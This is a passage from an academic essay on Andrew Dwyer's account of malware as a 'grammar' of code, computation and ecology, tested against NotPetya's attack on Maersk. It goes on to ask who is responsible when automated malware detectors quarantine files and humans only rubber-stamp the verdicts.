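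The weaker reading seems more likely, because in the abstract of *Ecological computationality* (2024) Dwyer still refers to "human decisions", which he describes as threaded together with environments and big data. His emphasis does seem to have changed, though. In his summary of the talk at King's College London, he describes human and computational cognition as working together but on "increasingly divergent paths", whereas "hybrid" suggests that they combine.

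Even the weaker reading has the awkward consequence that alerts may be closed without anyone deciding to close them. Suppose an analyst must approve every recommendation the agent makes. If she reads the evidence and sometimes disagrees, she is deciding, however much the agent has shaped what she sees. If she gets 400 recommendations in a day and approves them all unread, her approval involves no reflection and very little that is social. By Dwyer's criteria, the agent did not decide to close those alerts, and it is doubtful that the analyst did.

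## Why malware is more than a tool: the case of NotPetya

Malware usually runs without anyone approving each step. On the ordinary view, the attackers are still the ones who acted. The malware carried out what they intended, and any other harm was collateral damage. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took roughly this view of WannaCry and NotPetya, the two big outbreaks of 2017. Noran Shafik Fouad's *The Non-anthropocentric Informational Agents* quotes him describing both as deliberate attacks whose impact on Britain and its allies was accidental.

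Dwyer finds a similar view in *Sandworm*, Andy Greenberg's book about the Russian hackers behind NotPetya. Greenberg calls NotPetya a "cyberweapon", and Dwyer objects that the book attributes the malware's agency to the people who wrote it. He prefers to treat the outcome as a "political collaboration" between hackers and computers. Whether he is right depends largely on what NotPetya did on 27 June 2017 and why.

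### The three parts of a grammar

Dwyer treats malware as a grammar rather than a tool. In this grammar, three parts act together: the propositions that authors write, the computer's own reading and choosing (computational cognition), and the ecology in which the program runs. An instruction to encrypt documents but not music would be a proposition.

In *Cybersecurity's grammars* (online 2021, print 2023), Dwyer calls grammars "momentary alignments" and says that they are not structures. This is nearly the opposite of the fixed set of rules that the word suggests. A new grammar formed each time NotPetya ran on a particular machine, so Dwyer denies that NotPetya was a single event. He borrows the word from language because he thinks of computing as reading and writing. Hackers write texts, and computers read and act on them. People cannot read some of the texts involved, such as the circuits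 of a processor.

### What NotPetya did

The attackers reached their victims through M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian program for tax accounting. They had broken into the developer's systems by 14 April, according to *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the infected update to 22 June and the start of the spread to 27 June. NotPetya reached at least 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, though Ukrainian organisations suffered 75 per cent of the reported infections. The US government attributed it to the Russian military.

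Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread mainly by stealing login details from one computer and using them on others. It could also exploit a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March, but CISA judged stolen logins the more effective method in most cases. A company that had installed Microsoft's fix on every computer could still lose them if NotPetya stole an administrator's login.

NotPetya also behaved differently depending on which security products it found. Dwyer, who read the code at Sophos, reports that it did not damage the master boot record, which a computer needs to start, if it detected a Kaspersky product. If it detected a Norton or Symantec product, it did not use one of its ways of spreading. The American security firm CrowdStrike describes the same two rules in its *NotPetya Technical Analysis*. Dwyer cites that analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent,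 but VMware Carbon Black also found that the products changed what NotPetya did. CrowdStrike and Carbon Black disagree on some details, including whether the products affected the theft of login credentials.

The rule does not show why the hackers wrote it. Dwyer asks whether they wanted to protect Kaspersky's customers, and whether they held back elsewhere because Norton or Symantec would have caught them. They seem more likely to have been avoiding detection than protecting customers. CrowdStrike describes file encryption as a separate routine, so a computer with an intact boot record could presumably still lose its documents.

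NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but paying would probably have achieved nothing. Analysts at Sophos found omissions in the decryption code that, in Dwyer's account, made it impossible to restore the computer. CISA found no evidence of a link between the encryption key and the identifier shown to the victim, and considered it unlikely that anyone could recover the files. The email provider had also shut down the address for confirming payments. CrowdStrike's *NotPetya Technical Analysis Part II* later reported some potential for recovering the boot record, so Dwyer's claim that restoration was impossible is slightly too strong.

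### Seven minutes at Maersk

Maersk, a Danish shipping company that carries about a fifth of the world's trade, had an office in Ukraine. The office downloaded the infected update to a server on 22 June. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, told Computer Weekly that the company was due to move this server to the cloud. The day before the outbreak, an administrator logged on, took an inventory of the machine and logged off. The first login NotPetya stole therefore gave it access to almost everything. Banks said it "basically ran out of things to infect" after spreading through the network for seven minutes.

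Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and 17 of its port terminals had trouble with cranes and gates. By the laboratory's timeline, the company's global systems were down by 11.21 a.m. British time, nearly three hours before Adam ran into the room at Sophos, so the detection that followed could not have protected Maersk.

Dwyer puts the damage to Maersk at about $300 million. Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge* reported the company's own estimate that the attack would reduce its profit by $250–300 million. Idaho National Laboratory cites a later figure of $350 million from Maersk's former technology chief.

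Maersk also nearly lost the means to rebuild. NotPetya wiped all of its online domain controllers, the servers that store information on who can access a network. One survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Dwyer, following Greenberg, places this server in Ghana and connects its survival with "postcolonial energy infrastructures". But Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), and Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, both say it was in Lagos, Nigeria, and both were in a position to know. Dwyer's general point still holds, since the power supply is part of the ecology in either country, but the research he cites on electricity in Ghana and Uganda would not apply to a server in Lagos.

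Dwyer does not sort the facts one by one, but most of them fit one part of a grammar better than the others:

| What happened | Part of the grammar |
|---|---|
| The attackers put malware into an accounting update | Proposition |
| They wrote rules for machines with certain security products | Proposition |
| They left out a working way to reverse the damage | Proposition |
| On each machine, NotPetya checked for those products and acted on the result | Computational cognition |
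| It found login details and used them to reach other machines | Computational cognition |
| An administrator had logged on to the infected server the day before | Ecology |
| Maersk's network let one login reach almost everything | Ecology |
| An email provider shut down the address for confirming payments | Ecology |
| A power cut kept one domain controller offline | Ecology |

Maersk's losses are missing from the table because they resulted from all three parts together.

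### A reckless attacker with an unpredictable tool

Someone who thinks malware is only a tool can accept every row. To them, the propositions are the tool's design, the ecology is the circumstances in which the attackers used it, and "computational cognition" is the tool working as designed. A simple anti-tank mine explodes under a lorry but not under a person on foot, because its designers set the pressure that triggers it. They cannot know which lorry it will destroy, since that depends on the traffic. The mine contains no computer, so by Dwyer's criteria it chooses nothing, yet its explosion can be divided into a design, a response and surroundings just as NotPetya's attack can. On this view, the attack can be explained without a further actor, because the attackers released something they could not steer and did not much care whom it hit.

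Dwyer replies that propositions matter but "only come to matter in certain performances, in certain places, at certain times". The hackers knew roughly where their code would run but not what it would lead to, and he thinks it unlikely that they explicitly intended to cripple Maersk. This is plausible, but it shows only that the written code did not determine the outcome by itself, which is consistent with the tool view. In the Maersk case, most of the difference came from the ecology.

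The way NotPetya spread gives Dwyer a better argument. A mine stays where somebody laid it and responds to weight. NotPetya gathered login details from the machines it reached, so where it could go next depended on information that the hackers who wrote it had never seen. They wrote the method but could not have listed the machines, much as a classifier's developers cannot list the files it will block. The computer therefore contributes more than the mine does, though still only a little. Dwyer himself describes the rules about security products as "tightly defined" and says that malware remains closely tied to what hackers write. NotPetya gives strong support for studying ecologies, but its support for calling malware a political actor is fairly weak.

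The attackers' recklessness may explain why they accepted the risk of "collateral damage" abroad, but the grammar account also explains why Maersk lost so much in seven minutes and why it could recover. Because it separates the parts, we can ask what would have changed the result. The same code might have spread much less if the administrator had used an account with fewer privileges. Maersk's open network would have mattered less if the attackers had written a reliable check that confined the program to particular organisations. Powell told Dark Reading that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups, which helps explain why a server that happened to be offline became so valuable.

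However, defenders can act on this without a theory of computational agency. CISA had already advised organisations to segregate their networks, restrict administrator accounts and test their backups. These measures change the ecology, and they make just as much sense if NotPetya was only a tool.

### Fouad's emergent security

Fouad, a researcher in international relations, also argues that malware is more than an instrument, and cites Dwyer in support. She bases her argument on information instead of choice. Code is "syntactic" information, signs or bits considered apart from their meaning, but unlike most texts it also executes. Once on a machine, it can operate without human intervention and react to its surroundings. Its programmers may not fully understand it, because large programs have many authors and change through trial and error. Malware is even harder to predict because attackers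 cannot test it on systems they do not know it will reach. Fouad therefore calls code an "informational agent".

From this Fouad develops the idea of "emergent security". In complexity theory, behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions within a system and nobody can predict it by examining the parts alone. Fouad applies this idea to who becomes involved in an attack. WannaCry did not specifically target Britain's National Health Service, but by infecting it the malware made the service a major actor in cybersecurity. The service took much of the blame for failing to install a fix, and policymakers paid more attention to the security of health care. The malware had helped to determine who had to respond and what governments thought they should protect.

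Fouad and Dwyer agree that a hacker's intention does not directly determine the result, and neither thinks that code replaces human agency. They differ over what makes code an agent. Dwyer relies on the claim that computers interpret signs and make choices. Fouad attributes to code only an "agency of influence", without intention, consciousness or free will. Her claim is easier to accept because it avoids the dispute over whether computers interpret, but influence alone is not enough to make something an agent. The power cut in Lagos greatly influenced Maersk's recovery, yet it would be strange to call it an agent. Fouad can answer that code is distinctive because it is autonomous, reacts to its environment and takes initiative. But she takes these criteria from computer science and accepts that simpler programs meet fewer of them. NotPetya was autonomous and reactive, but it followed fixed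 rules, which makes it hard to credit with much initiative.

Unpredictability is also weak evidence of agency, since the weather is unpredictable too. It is also unclear whether NotPetya behaved unexpectedly at Maersk. Fouad writes that its mechanisms for verifying targets failed, which let it infect organisations far from Ukraine. But CrowdStrike describes a search for machines the program could reach and mentions no check of their country. NotPetya entered Maersk through a Ukrainian office and spread abroad through the company's own network. Its reach may have surprised its developers even though the code worked as written.

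Fouad draws firmer policy conclusions than Dwyer does. Because attackers cannot fully control malware, she warns against treating "active cyber defence", which can include hacking an adversary's systems, as safely defensive. She also wants governments to prioritise secure software over collecting vulnerabilities for their own attacks. These recommendations are reasonable, but they do not depend on code being an agent, because malware's unreliability as a weapon is enough to justify restraint.

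### Ecologies in government policy

Dwyer has since used the idea of ecology in policy work, but without the claim about computational choice. In *Securing converged technologies* (2025), Dwyer and Mikaela Brough, a doctoral researcher at Royal Holloway, studied how combinations of technologies, such as AI with quantum computing, might affect cybersecurity. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the work, and the government published it in August 2025. Dwyer interviewed 16 experts for about an hour each, and another four attended a three-hour workshop, partly to check the early analysis.

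The experts struggled to name new combinations and often relied on lists from NATO and the European Union. They were more confident about the conditions that shape how people adopt technology, which Dwyer and Brough group into geopolitics, markets and everyday practice. The report's term for these conditions is "technology ecologies", each defined as "an assemblage of known, and unknown, objects, processes, and networks". The results of these parts acting together are hard to assess from technical capabilities alone. Six participants gave the example of the smartphone, which changed security through social media, subscriptions and people's habits as well as through better hardware, so a government that had studied only the hardware would have missed much of the change.

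The definition includes unknown objects, so it excludes little. It also blurs a distinction that was useful in the case of NotPetya. A grammar separates what authors write from the surroundings where it runs, but a technology ecology seems to contain both.

Participants mentioned AI more than any other technology when discussing opportunities and risks. They generally expected it to help defenders more than attackers, especially by detecting threats and automating the first line of defence, but they disagreed about how much attackers would gain. Five mentioned finding software vulnerabilities, which AI has since begun to do in large numbers. Another concern was that automating junior work would leave fewer people with basic security skills.

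One participant said that companies that buy an intrusion detection system turn it down until its alerts stop bothering them, "when it's hopeless". This is the same problem as the classifier's threshold, except that the customer adjusts the setting and may do so to be disturbed less. A vendor could improve the model considerably without changing that habit. The example supports Dwyer and Brough's argument that technical capability does not determine how useful AI will be.

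The study has clear limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They recruited nearly all the participants from their own contacts, and they warn against generalising from 20 people. The interviews were remote and covered a wide subject quickly, and the analysis involved subjective judgement. Dwyer had been writing about ecologies since his thesis, and the researchers applied the term to what participants said about context, so its use in the report is not independent support for his theory. In their main interview questions, the researchers did not ask whether computers make choices, and an expert who regards malware purely as a tool could agree with almost everything the report says about ecologies.

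## Who answers for an automated security judgement

Even if computers collaborated with hackers in the damage at Maersk, Dwyer still holds the hackers, and everyone else in cybersecurity, responsible for the propositions they write. But he also argues that nobody fully controls what follows from those propositions, because people can know little about a computer's workings.

### From opacity to responsibility

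Dwyer cites *Cloud Ethics* (2020), by the Durham geographer Louise Amoore, for the claim that nobody can simply read a machine-learning algorithm's code and identify the point where its training data and software led to a particular output. Amoore's *Machine learning political orders* (2022) contrasts machine learning with older, rules-based software, using credit as an example. A rules-based program might class an applicant as high-risk if her income is below one figure and her savings are below another. If the bank refused her, she could at least ask for the rule and dispute the figures. A deep neural network has no such rule. It learns features from data, layer by layer, without engineers designing them. In image recognition, for instance, the first layer typically detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and later ones detect parts of familiar objects.

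Dwyer then argues, using Fazi's idea of computation as "alien" thought, that the difficulty is more than a problem of scale that better tools could overcome. He also cites Fazi in rejecting the assumption that computers must be knowable because they rest on mathematical logic. On this view, an analyst could follow every multiplication inside a classifier and still find nothing that corresponds to her own idea of "suspicious".

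If that is right, people can neither foresee everything a system will do nor fully reconstruct it afterwards. Dwyer writes that they are still responsible for their propositions but lack "explicit control" of the geopolitical consequences. Drawing on Amoore, he adds that computation brings doubt into security, and that developers must not dismiss this doubt as "the error, bug, or glitch".

The second step seems too strong for NotPetya, because Dwyer read its rules about Kaspersky and Norton and could say what the program would do when it detected either product. He qualifies the claim, saying grammars resist this kind of examination "at least partially", and it is more plausible for a trained classifier.

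Opacity alone also does not establish responsibility. A vendor could cite it as an excuse, since people don't usually blame someone for what she could not have known. To rule out this excuse, Dwyer needs the premise that people answer for what they write even when they cannot foresee all its effects. He asserts this premise but does not argue for it. He asks how closely we can hold the hackers, or Maersk's IT department, responsible for the full consequences of NotPetya, but does not answer the question.

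### Two thousand alarms

An illustrative example makes the question easier to handle. Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 99 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the benign ones:

- True alarms: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,000 = 999

Ten malicious files get through, and the chance that an alarm is right is 990 / 1,989, or just under one half. The error rates are the same as in the earlier classifier example, where fewer than one alarm in ten was right. The only difference is that this company has ten times as much malware among its files. So a customer who knows the detector's code and error rates still can't tell how far to trust an alarm, because that depends partly on the customer's own computers, which belong to what Dwyer calls the ecology.

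The detector may produce all 999 false alarms while working exactly as its makers set it. Nobody can say in advance which benign files it will flag, but anyone who knows the rates can estimate how many. Dwyer's doubt goes deeper than error rates, but his warning is most useful here.

Suppose one of the 999 is a payroll program, and the security product quarantines it (moves it somewhere it cannot run) the day before payday. Several people made decisions that contributed to this, most of them before anyone at the company installed the program.

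Analysts supplied the labels in the training data. In an essay for H-Diplo and RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable III-4* (2024), an exchange among security scholars, Dwyer explains that people could once link a verdict to the analyst who wrote the signature. Machine learning draws instead on signatures that analysts at many vendors wrote over many years and pooled in repositories such as VirusTotal. Those analysts may not understand the logic an algorithm derives from their work. It would be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the verdict on the payroll program.

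The threshold and the automatic response are easier to trace. Staff at the vendor set the threshold, and somebody, perhaps an administrator at the customer, configured the product to quarantine files instead of only raising an alert. The quarantine setting probably matters more for the payroll department, because the same false alarm would have done little harm if the product had waited for a person to confirm it.

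In the essay, Dwyer calls analysts "fundamental to the decision of what is, and is not, malicious". That is true of the labels, but no analyst considered the payroll program. In his terms, the detector made a choice about the program, but nobody decided to quarantine it, because people's decisions were about the detector. Whoever turned on automatic quarantine can still be held responsible, because they accepted that the product would sometimes block legitimate software.

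Dwyer's essay discusses a dispute over an automatic response. In 2015, Israeli intelligence operatives inside the network of Kaspersky, the Moscow-based vendor, discovered hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA concluded that the Russian government had used Kaspersky's systems to obtain them. Kaspersky said that it had collected the tools inadvertently, through routine automated protection. Its product had scanned an NSA contractor's files and sent them to the company.

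Dwyer finds Kaspersky's explanation plausible, because many vendors upload suspicious files for analysis and most products would probably flag at least some of the agency's tools. But he says nobody can independently establish whether the Russian government was behind it. The United States barred Kaspersky from federal systems in 2017 anyway, arguing that the company threatened the confidentiality and integrity of government information. The ban was reasonable even if Kaspersky was telling the truth, because the danger came from where the uploaded files went and who might get hold of them there. An inspector who read only the code might have passed the upload feature as ordinary.

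### What a reviewer adds

A person could confirm each quarantine as a safeguard, but to judge the file she would need to know things like who installed it, what it does when it runs and which department depends on it. Suppose her screen shows only the file's name and a score of 0.93. She may know that about half the alarms are false, but she can't tell which half, so she can do little more than apply a second threshold by hand. Even at two minutes each, 1,989 alarms would take her about 66 hours to review.

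Amoore describes algorithms as condensing "multiple potentials to a single output", which then appears to resolve a political difficulty. She is writing about states and voters, but a file's malware score of 0.93 is a small example of the same thing. The file may be malware or legitimate software that somebody compressed with an unusual tool, and the reviewer can't see the second possibility from the score.

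If she telephones the payroll department and releases the program, she has made a decision in Dwyer's sense. She could also click without deciding anything, like the analyst who approved 400 recommendations unread, but in this example the company could tell the difference from its own records. A careful and well-informed reviewer should release about half of the flagged files, so a reviewer who confirms 98 per cent of them is either not reviewing them or not getting the information she needs.

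This suggests that anyone overseeing such a system should examine how the customer has deployed it as well as how the vendor built it. They should find out what reviewers see, how long they have to decide, whether they are allowed to release a file and how often they do, and what happens to people whose software the product blocks by mistake.

These are inferences from Dwyer's ideas, not his recommendations. Neither *Cybersecurity's grammars* nor the 2024 essay sets out a procedure for oversight. Dwyer comes closest in his research agenda, where he asks researchers to study when and how grammars take effect, whom they affect, and how they continue or change existing harms. He also wants new methods for treating a computer's outputs as choices, instead of assuming that someone can always correct them by adjusting the code.

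Amoore is more sceptical about oversight. She argues that people who hope to govern machine learning through regulation or "AI ethics" are appealing to a different order of knowledge from the one that deep learning produces. She may be right, but an auditor can count how many quarantines a reviewer overturned without settling what kind of knowledge, if any, a neural network produces.

Recent research on security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts, gives some support for involving people. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could take them less effort and be more readable and consistent. These findings favour involving people in the work itself over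 asking for their approval at the end, though the study covered summaries, not verdicts on files.

Analysts may also prefer to use AI this way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports on a 2025 study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months. The most common uses were understanding commands (31 per cent) and writing or editing text (22 per cent). Both uses help analysts with their own work, though the study covered a single organisation.

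Analysts can also review a decision after the machine has acted. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) tested an AI assistant called CyberAlly in a simulated operations centre. Its sorting of alerts cut false positives from 70 to 35 per cent, and analysts reversed blocks that it had made unintentionally. A reversal is better evidence than an approval that the analyst made a decision, since the analyst must at least have disagreed with the machine. But a reversal would help the payroll department only if someone noticed the problem before payday. Analysts in a simulation may also be more attentive than those at the end of a night shift.

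In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to make things up, and most insisted on keeping a person involved. One participant wanted developers to tune the models towards false positives so that they would miss fewer attacks. A missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, but this tuning would also give reviewers more alarms and less time for each, which is likely to make them rely on the model more. Many participants were willing to adopt the models despite their worries, citing competitive pressure.

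### Whether shared agency dilutes blame

One objection to Dwyer is that if hackers, computers and power supplies all contribute to an attack, each seems to bear only part of the blame. A company could use this argument to blame its algorithm whenever something went wrong.

Blaming one person doesn't usually reduce the blame left for others, although the objection assumes it does. Two people who rob a bank together are each fully guilty of the robbery. Criminal law can also punish recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harming others. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd cannot control whom the bullet hits, and that is much of what makes the act so wrong. The hackers' lack of control over NotPetya might likewise count against them.

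In October 2020, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the "worldwide deployment of destructive malware". Dwyer cites the announcement for the size of the losses but does not discuss what it implies about blame. The charges are not convictions, and they do not establish that recklessness was their legal basis. But they show that prosecutors could charge people over destructive malware without first settling how much the computers contributed. Dwyer can accept this, because a grammar explains how the harm came about, and a court can use that explanation without reducing anyone's sentence.

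The objection is more troublesome for defenders, whose mistakes are rarely as clear-cut as firing into a crowd. Accepting 999 false alarms may well be worthwhile to catch 990 malicious files. Whether the vendor and the customer took a justified risk depends on what they knew and what they did about it, including whether the vendor disclosed the error rates, whether the customer tested the detector on its own machines before turning on automatic quarantine, and whether the payroll department could get its program back quickly. If they knew the rates, "nobody could have predicted this particular mistake" is a poor excuse.

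Not knowing a detector's error rates is a better excuse if the rates have changed, as they may when a vendor retrains the detector on its own verdicts. Somebody then has to be responsible for measuring them again, or everyone involved can truthfully say they didn't know the new rates.

Responsibility also depends on what counts as a mistake, which people may dispute. Dwyer's *Prefiguring Responsibility*, a post published by RISCS (the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security) in August 2025, is about the Pall Mall Process. Britain and France launched this diplomatic effort in 2024 to limit irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. The post discusses states and companies, but one of its points also applies to automated judgement. Legitimate and illegitimate uses involve similar technology, so a detector that examines only the tool cannot tell them apart, as with the jealous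 partner's tracking app.

Governments disagree about legitimate use too. Dwyer reports that the initial declaration had 38 signatories by February 2025, but only 25 signed the later code of practice, which had more detailed obligations. He adds that responsibility looks different from Moscow and Beijing than from Berlin and London. A vendor with customers in all four cities would have to adopt somebody's standard for labelling such tools, and could reasonably be asked to defend it.

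### How far explanations can open a model

A second objection is that Dwyer underestimates how much people can find out about a model. One common way to explain a model's verdict is to change part of the input and record how the score changes. Suppose the payroll program's score falls from 0.93 to 0.30 when an analyst removes the traces of the tool that compressed it. She has good reason to think the verdict depended heavily on the tool. If she also knows that many small software firms use it, she may have enough evidence to release the file.

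The method does not locate a single point in the network where the verdict arose, so its explanation could be useful even if Dwyer's first step is correct. Dwyer partly allows for this when he says, following Amoore, that some algorithms may be able to give "partial accounts" of themselves. But he also says that we can never truly grasp the politics of a detection informed by machine learning, and can only glimpse its grammar. His argument doesn't support such a firm limit. How much an account leaves out will depend on the model and the method, and a partial account may be all a reviewer needs.

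An explanation still has to help the person who reads it, and some evidence suggests it may not. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment outside security in which people predicted income and criminal reoffending with advice from an AI model. Some participants also saw analyses written by a language model, either one after another or all at once. Neither format significantly changed their accuracy, or how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

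A non-significant result does not prove that the analyses had no effect. Malware analysts also have an advantage over these participants because they can check an explanation against the disassembled program. But the experiment gives reason not to assume that more text on the screen improves judgement. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that designers of security systems often make this assumption. It also finds few empirical studies of how signals such as a model's displayed confidence affect what analysts escalate, particularly where one kind of error is much more serious than the other.

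A company could test this on its own staff by mixing known benign files and known malware into the reviewers' queue, showing explanations to only some reviewers, and comparing how many files of each kind the two groups release. Without the malware, a reviewer who released everything would get a perfect score.
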